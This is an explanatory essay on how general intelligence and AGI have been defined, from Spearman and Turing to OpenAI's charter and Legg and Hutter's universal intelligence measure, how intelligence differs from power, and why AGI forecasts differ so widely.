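# General intelligence and the assumed power of future AI

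## What is meant by general intelligence, AGI and power

General intelligence is the ability to perform well, or to learn to perform well, across many kinds of cognitive task. Psychologists began using the phrase at the start of the twentieth century for something that people appear to have in differing amounts, and computer scientists later applied it to machines. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with general intelligence, and most writers use humans as the standard of comparison. Writers disagree about which tasks count and how well the system has to do them. A superintelligence would be a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all areas.

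Forecasts about advanced AI often assume that general intelligence is a single thing, of which a machine could have more than any person, and that a machine with enough of it would have enormous power. Whether general intelligence is a coherent and measurable concept is a separate question from how much power over the world a great deal of it would bring.

Whether a machine has general intelligence and how much power it has are separate questions. Even if psychologists and engineers agreed on a perfect test of general intelligence, a machine with the highest score ever would change very little if it had no network connection, no money and nobody willing to act on its advice. A machine could also be dangerous if general intelligence didn't exist. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," says Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley,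 in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with others. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Even if she is right, a machine that was superb at breaking into computer networks and mediocre at everything else could still do a great deal of harm. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht says that current models are useful in many ways and that he doesn't think it matters whether they count as generally intelligent.

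### A calculator, a chess program, an adult and a firm

When people call a competent adult more intelligent than a pocket calculator, they mean that she can do many kinds of tasks and learn new ones. The calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, but it can only do arithmetic. A chess program has a harder task, because it must choose among moves whose consequences nobody can list in full, but it only plays chess. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could not have played bridge unless its engineers had written it a new program. A competent adult would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but she can read a lease, make dinner from what is in the fridge, notice that a friend is upset, and learn a new job in a few months.

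General intelligence involves at least two quantities, how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do. In a *Nature* comment, four academics at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) call these depth and breadth. Erika Johnson of the same university reports their view that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either. The AI researcher Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, similarly writes that he knows of no research project that aims to build a system able to solve all problems, though critics sometimes read "general" that way. He and his colleague Ben Goertzel meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

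Breadth and depth can also vary from task to task in ways that look odd to us. Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. A system that does long division perfectly but cannot fold a shirt has an uneven (or "jagged") ability profile, so it has no obvious place on a single scale from stupid to clever.

Agency is distinct from intelligence. It means pursuing goals over time through one's own actions, which includes starting tasks, keeping to them and adjusting without instruction. The calculator has none, since it does nothing until someone presses a key. The chess program has a little, since it works towards checkmate for fifty moves, but it never decides to play. The adult has plenty. People, too, can be intelligent without having much agency, like a brilliant adviser who never gets anything started. Definitions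 of AGI differ on whether it requires agency. Chen and his colleagues hold that greater autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, though they think it makes responsible design and shared governance more urgent.

Power is the ability to change the world in line with one's goals. It depends on intelligence, but also on resources, access and what other actors do. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can produce an airliner, which no employee could do alone. This takes a lot of intelligence, as well as factories, credit, suppliers, licences and contracts that a court will enforce. If a judge froze the firm's accounts and a regulator withdrew its licences, it would lose most of its power, even though its engineers would be as intelligent as before.

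### Where the words come from

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how clever schoolchildren were in class, and how much common sense others thought they had outside it, with how finely they could tell apart tones, shades of light and weights. Children who ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the others. He inferred that some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" lay behind all of them. He left the nature of this function for later work and wrote that the claim needed far wider evidence before anyone should accept it even as a general principle. Psychologists now write *g* for the statistical factor that accounts for this pattern, which they extract using factor analysis. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman never found it easy to say what *g* was, though he suspected a kind of "mental energy". The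 phrase "general intelligence" has therefore from the beginning covered both a pattern in test scores and a guess about its cause.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to deserve discussion and replaced it with one based on a party game. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typed messages exclude looks, voice and strength from the test but allow questions on almost any other subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet and finds checkmate in a chess problem. Asked to add two numbers, the witness takes half a minute and gets the sum wrong by a hundred,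 a mistake a person might make.

The imitation game tests breadth, though Turing did not use that word. He saw that a machine could fail the game even if it did something that should count as thinking, because what it did might be very unlike what people do. He called this a strong objection but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine did play well. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

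His paper also contains an idea that is easy to confuse with general intelligence, the universality of digital computers. Given enough storage and time, one digital computer can carry out any computing process that another can, but somebody has to write a new program for each job. Every laptop is universal in this sense, even one that runs only a calculator, whereas general intelligence would be a property of the software.

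Turing's test required a machine to pass for a person. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician Irving John Good, set a higher standard. It opens with the claim that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which it defines as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is an early form of the modern notion of superintelligence. Good added that, since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which is the basis of the argument for an intelligence explosion.

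Hopes for general-purpose machines were once high. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". According to Wang, most researchers gave up on general-purpose systems over the next two decades and turned to particular problems such as chess.

The goal of building artificial general intelligence is older than the phrase. The earliest use known to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, is from 1997, although Science News dates the phrase to the middle of the twentieth century. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the military consequences of molecular manufacturing. In this hypothetical technology, tiny machines assemble products (and more tiny machines) atom by atom. Gubrud defined advanced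 artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in practically any industrial or military operation. He thought such a system didn't need to be conscious, as long as it could do a person's work, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of Spearman's *g*, but he had reservations about the term because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. The futurist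 Ray Kurzweil favoured "strong AI", but philosophers already used that term for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

The name AGI was partly polemical. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers used it to call the field back to its original goal after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a slight on everyone else's work. The meaning of the term also changed. Earlier tests of a general machine required a body. One test, which people often credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. When robots kept struggling with objects, Mitchell says, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet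 connection.

The most influential definition of AGI today comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose April 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the charter at the time. The definition uses performance at work as the measure, where Spearman used mental tests and Turing used conversation, and it makes agency part of the concept. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

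OpenAI's wording has changed. *The OpenAI Mission*, by co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous" systems. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which need not mean the same thing. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

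### Models, agents and tests

Most current arguments about AGI concern language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and computes which small piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by repeating this, adding each new piece to what came before. Developers train it by having it predict the continuation of enormous amounts of existing text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions, without entering rules of grammar or facts of law by hand. They usually then train it further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check.

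A model on its own only produces output, while an agent is a model run in a loop with software that carries out the commands it produces. The user states a goal, such as finding out why a website has stopped working, and the software passes it to the model with a list of available tools, for example a web browser and a command line. The model produces a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next command. This repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished or someone stops it. Engineers use "agent" for any software arranged this way, but these systems vary a lot in how much agency they have, in the sense of keeping to a goal and adjusting on their own.

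Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is often one number for the whole set. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València complained to Science News that many developers publish only this number, and not which kinds of question the model got right and wrong. This makes generality hard to judge, because an average doesn't show whether a model is much better at some kinds of task than at others.

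The harness is the software around the model during a test. It presents the task, connects the tools, stores or discards the model's notes, and sets the number of attempts and when a run ends. The same model can get different scores under different harnesses, just as a student might get a different mark with scrap paper and three tries at each question than when answering aloud and at once. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

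### Three claims about power

"AI will be more powerful than us" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

It may mean that a machine will be *more capable than any person*. Good's definition takes this form, comparing the machine with individual humans, however clever. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because large firms already outperform any individual at a great many tasks without ruling the world.

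Or it may mean that a machine will be *able to prevail over humanity*, which means over all its opponents acting together. Strategists call this a decisive advantage. Whether a machine could gain it depends on how many opponents there are, what they own, how early they notice, and whether they have comparable machines. It also matters who holds the advantage. In 2026 Altman worried about power in the hands of a few companies that control superintelligence, in which case people would hold it. Other writers have in mind a machine that acts for itself.

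The strongest reading is that a machine will be *able to do anything*. Few people say this outright, but some come close. Kurzweil forecasts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today", which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives as an example of "quasi-divine" talk. A billion times is still a finite amount, and the forecast is about intelligence, which leaves open how much the machines could do in the world.

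A chess problem in Turing's specimen dialogue illustrates the gaps between these claims. The interrogator has only a king, on its home square. The witness, who moves next, has a king and a rook placed to give checkmate in one move. Even the best chess player imaginable would lose from the interrogator's position. A player can therefore be better than every human being, and beat all of them from an equal start, without being able to win from every position. Nor does winning require all-round superiority, since anyone who knows how the rook moves could give that mate.

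Gubrud kept the claims apart as early as 1997. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire and its copies would not need twenty years of schooling. He expected a war machine that ran itself to go well beyond anything in history, but wrote that there would "still be limits to what it can do". He thought a nation far enough ahead in molecular manufacturing could plausibly disarm all its rivals, but found it implausible that any nation would get that far ahead, since the others would be hurrying to catch up.

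The three claims need different evidence. Tests against skilled people help show whether a machine is more capable than any person. Judging whether it could prevail over humanity requires looking at resources, rivals and the course of real conflicts. The claim that it could do anything conflicts with physics and the theory of computation, but showing that no machine could do everything does not show that no machine could prevail over humanity.

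## Definitions compared, and what they do to forecasts

A definition of AGI has to settle two questions, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses them as axes to sort the existing definitions. The first is whether a system must do tasks "out of the box" or may learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything humans can do that is important.

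OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so it counts only human tasks that somebody will pay for. *Levels of AGI*, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, also measures performance, but over a wide range of human tasks, paid or unpaid. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the framework separates depth of performance from breadth and puts frontier language models at its lowest level, "Emerging AGI". It reserves "Competent AGI", the level that matches what most people had meant by AGI, for systems that nobody had yet released. The levels let people report progress without declaring that AGI has arrived, but anyone forecasting its date still has to choose which level counts.

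Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence by how well an agent does across all computable environments, which is the widest scope possible. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by learning, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues also prefer a definition based on learning. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and at useful tasks that humans can't do.

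The difference between performing tasks and learning new ones matters most when work changes. Suppose a company trained a model on every task in every existing office job. The model could meet OpenAI's definition at release and still be useless in a job created a year later. By Chollet's definition, it would score badly and a bright ten-year-old would score well, although the child outperforms hardly anyone at economically valuable work.

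Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on ability tests, skill acquisition or a ladder of levels, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence. Even if some of them are wrong, the definitions still measure different quantities, so more evidence about one quantity may not settle a dispute about another.

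Goldfeder and colleagues reject every earlier definition they examine. They want a definition to be feasible, consistent with the word "general", and assessable. They say OpenAI's fails because it covers only a subset of tasks and because testing it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks. (Their table lists this definition twice, once misattributed to Morris and colleagues, and gives a different reason each time.) Their replacement has a similar weakness. It is based on how fast a system learns new tasks that have "utility", but they leave utility undefined, so someone would still have to choose which tasks to test.

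### Are people general?

Most of these definitions use humans as the example of a general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, thinks humans are a bad example. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called the whole concept meaningless on a podcast in late 2025. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive the problems they can't handle. For example, he said "we suck at" chess because playing it well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and human brains have too little memory for a broad search.

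His paper with Goldfeder develops the example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, so he represents the furthest that humans have adapted to chess. Yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that easily beats him. The paper argues that calling him good at chess means only that he is good for a human. People also cannot navigate by echo the way bats do. On this view, evolution tuned humans to the tasks that kept their ancestors alive, so people adapt very well within that range but poorly outside it.

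Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine could. He regards human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He countered the chess example by saying he was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

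LeCun and his co-authors answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but even if brains are, their memory, time and attention are finite. A person can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

The chess example shows that human performance is a poor upper limit, because a machine can far exceed it even at a game people have studied for centuries. Nothing special need happen at "human level". The example doesn't show that people lack generality in the comparative sense, in which an adult is more general than a chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this when they write that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

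Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines proves less than he wants because it sets too easy a test. Someone who needed a million years to learn calculus would pass, since the test allows as much time as the learning takes. The reply about the space of functions demands too much. Almost all possible functions have no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list all its values. No finite machine can learn more than a tiny fraction of these functions, and nobody has any reason to learn the rest.

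The 747 is better evidence, because nothing in the life of a hunter-gatherer resembled aircraft design. People can evidently adapt well beyond the tasks that shaped them. Stretching the range of evolved tasks to include designing aeroplanes would leave "specialised" with very little meaning. But no single person designed the 747, so some of the generality that Hassabis admires may belong to societies with writing, schools and engineering firms.

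Both men accept that human memory is finite, that computers win at chess and that people learn an enormous variety of things. They disagree about whether to call that general, and perhaps also about the factual question of whether one broad system can match the best specialist at every task. Goldfeder and colleagues think it can't. They cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins, and note that training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. But they allow an exception for a broad system that specialises internally, for instance by routing each problem to a different part of itself. Some large models already work this way, so one generalist differs less from a team of specialists than their slogan about proteins and laundry suggests.

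### Has AGI already arrived?

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) measure intelligence by breadth and depth. They assume that people have general intelligence, which LeCun denies, and set aside the view that nobody has it as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers this the important step in their argument and doubts that Turing would have taken it.

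Their working definition of general intelligence is "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think general intelligence has no sharp border, so any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but people can still recognise clear cases. A human has it, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't. General intelligence, they say, doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. Nor does a system have to work the way a human does, since an intelligent alien might not. It also doesn't have to be superintelligent, since that requirement would exclude every human.

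Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system passes school exams and holds a reasonable conversation. At the expert level, it wins medals in international competitions, solves doctoral problems in several fields and writes complex software. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries and consistently beats leading experts in many fields. They hold that language models have reached the expert level, and that general intelligence doesn't require the superhuman level because hardly any human reaches it. They conclude that AGI already exists, since people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

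They also answer several objections. One is that models need far more examples than a child does. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Another objection is that models start nothing on their own. They reply that the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent if it had answered every question correctly, even though it spoke only when asked. Anyone who defines intelligence as learning will find the chess reply beside the point, because it treats the speed of learning as irrelevant, and for Chollet that speed is most of what intelligence is.

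Several philosophers at Daily Nous were unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics require control of a body, which humans also have. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, and that the Delphi comparison rules this out too quickly.

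Tim Maudlin objected to the method, arguing that a large enough look-up table could in principle store a good reply to every possible conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. So the same output can be evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine, because we know how differently the two came about. He compared this to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough unless you know that many people have spent years making convincing imitations. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, roughly the theory that anything that does what minds do is a mind. Maudlin rejects the version based only on outputs.

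Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in a letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of reaching their conclusion by weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers replaced this with benchmark scores or economic value.

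Gubrud's 1997 definition complicates this history because it was already about replacing people at work. The reply cites Legg and Hutter for the original standard, but they measure only how well an agent achieves goals and ignore its inner workings. That fits badly with the reply's other main argument, that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. Few would infer that the pigeons had an abstract concept of a person. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human evaluators did. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. Comparing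 only the final ratings would miss this difference, which would matter to anyone relying on the models in hard cases.

The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. The reply cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Even if he is right, the gain could be small because of slow adoption, unsuitable data or regulation, so we could infer little from it about how intelligent the systems are.

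Some of these disputes are about facts that testing can establish, such as whether a model stays accurate when a task changes slightly, finishes long jobs without help, and becomes less confident when the evidence is poor. The reply is negative on all three, but it describes the systems of early 2026, and a better model could make it out of date without any change of definition. Other disputes are about what "general intelligence" means, and no test result can show whether it requires goals of one's own, a body or a human-like mechanism. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any level of performance would persuade him that a system very unlike a human was intelligent, he answered, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in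 one sense and lacks it in another. That seems right to me as a description of the evidence, but it doesn't help someone who needs a yes or a no to act on.

### Dropping the term

If so much of the argument is about the word "AGI", researchers could stop using it as a goal, as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper lists six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who share a term assume that they share an aim. Another is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The paper also objects that definitions of intelligence are presented as neutral science when they contain judgements about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter, for example, gives priority to work that the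 economy pays for.

They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs a single aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is no more precise than AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health, another concept that contains a judgement about what is desirable. The comparison also gives a reason to keep the word "intelligence". Anyone can tell that a marathon runner is healthier than a man with pneumonia, even though nobody can say exactly where health ends. Chen and colleagues reason similarly when they contrast a human with a calculator. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite work on privacy which holds that disagreement helps the concept adapt to new circumstances, and they do not claim that a contested concept is useless.

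Doctors can work with a vague idea of health partly because they rarely aim at it directly. They aim at a certain blood pressure, or at survival five years after an operation. Researchers can likewise use "general intelligence" to compare clear cases while measuring something narrower. But the term works badly as a trigger for a commitment, such as OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI, because someone has to decide what "close to AGI" means. A forecast of the year AGI will arrive similarly depends on someone deciding what counts as AGI.

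### What the wording does to a date

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers on when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning "unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it was 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

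The same survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for every task. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The researchers say they don't know why the gap is so large, but that the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

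The gap had already appeared in the 2023 survey. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put it at 69 years in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. They add that framing the same definition differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. They suggest that the question about occupations involves economic deployment as well as capability, but it asks when occupations will become automatable, whether or not anyone has automated them. More likely, people picture different things when they think of "tasks" and of "occupations". In either case, the respondents came from one pool of researchers, so most of the gap must come from the questions.

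Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that used the AI Impacts definition but asked people who had chosen to take part in a forecasting exercise. Half of them expected such machines by 2030, twelve years before the AI Impacts date. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, in most cases five years or less, and respondents as a group were unusually worried about catastrophe. The wording may also have had some effect. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers describe the target as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, while Epoch AI says the definition appears to include robotics. Respondents who ignored physical work were forecasting an easier target.

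The AI Impacts sample is also skewed. It consists of people who published at six leading venues in 2023, and about one in ten of those invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at such venues.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a later date for what looks like an easier target. In April and May 2026 it asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.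 If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI being developed at all, which is easy to miss. If one treats these medians as the beliefs of a single expert, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. By 2065 it is three-quarters of 80 per cent, or 60 per cent. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it does not reach 50 per cent until around 2057. The AI Impacts date of 2042 has no such condition, so the surveys are about fifteen years apart, not eight.

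The likelier causes of this gap are the choice of experts and the form of the Institute's question, which asks when a majority of its panel will agree and so includes any delay in recognising the system. The difficulty of the target cannot explain the gap. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, would easily meet the Institute's standard once it was on sale. The Institute's date should therefore be earlier, especially since its panel answered over a year later, after further progress in AI.

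Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, it showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker target is a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on a test of everyday language and on school mathematics, and learn an old video game. The stronger target adds a harder Turing test, exam and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the car requirement could make this target harder to reach than AI that does remote office work. The target is too easy in other respects, since a system could meet it without being able to pursue a long project or have an original scientific idea.

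The forecasters also differ from the other groups here. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters considered the same definition and gave only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. But they answered before ChatGPT's release, so their caution may be due as much to when they were surveyed as to who they were.

| Forecast | Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
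|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | The same pool of researchers | Machines are able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Survey described by Epoch AI | Self-selected forecasters | The AI Impacts target for tasks | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
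| Metaculus, weak | Website users, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong | Website users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | 2032 |

A still newer poll used a definition of AGI close to that of Chen and colleagues. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside their original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five. The sample is small, but about two-thirds said AGI already exists or expected it within five years, while just over half said that reaching it would take a fundamental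 breakthrough.

Better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Although that target leaves little room for argument about its meaning, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Sarma and colleagues found that specialists with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

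## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

If a machine could have more general intelligence than any person, there should be some scale on which it scores higher. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to construct a scale that would work for a person, a fly or a program. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

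In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, exam or job fits this format. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. Nobody tells the agent its goal in words, so it has to learn from the rewards what counts as success.

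The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance. The total reward in each cannot exceed 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
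- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about a millionth.

The score $\Upsilon$ is the sum of the agent's expected rewards, each multiplied by the weight of its environment.

Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, measures how much pattern something has. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, because a loop can print it. A string of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string.

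The measure gives simple environments more weight for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity. Second, the weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, and they want a measure that rewards it on average.

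Mathematically, the weights only need to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The justification for shrinking them in this particular way is Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to the razor, though it supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments.

Some of the scores are reasonable. An agent that acts at random does badly, and Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward beats Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would score. They suspect that the human score may not be that high compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. The scale could therefore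 rank people below a program that has little practical use.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that maximises this measure. It starts with every possible environment, weighted as in the formula. After each turn it discards the environments that contradict what it has observed. For each available action, it then works out all the futures that could follow in the remaining environments, and it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a theory than an algorithm.

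Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for something, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for determining which. A computer can keep finding shorter programs, but it can't always confirm that it has found the shortest. Even if $K$ were known, averaging over all possible futures would take far too long.

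The agent's score is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, but statisticians still have useful tests for randomness. Their defence seems fair. A practical test could generate environment programs, run the agent in each and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) proposed an approximation of the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

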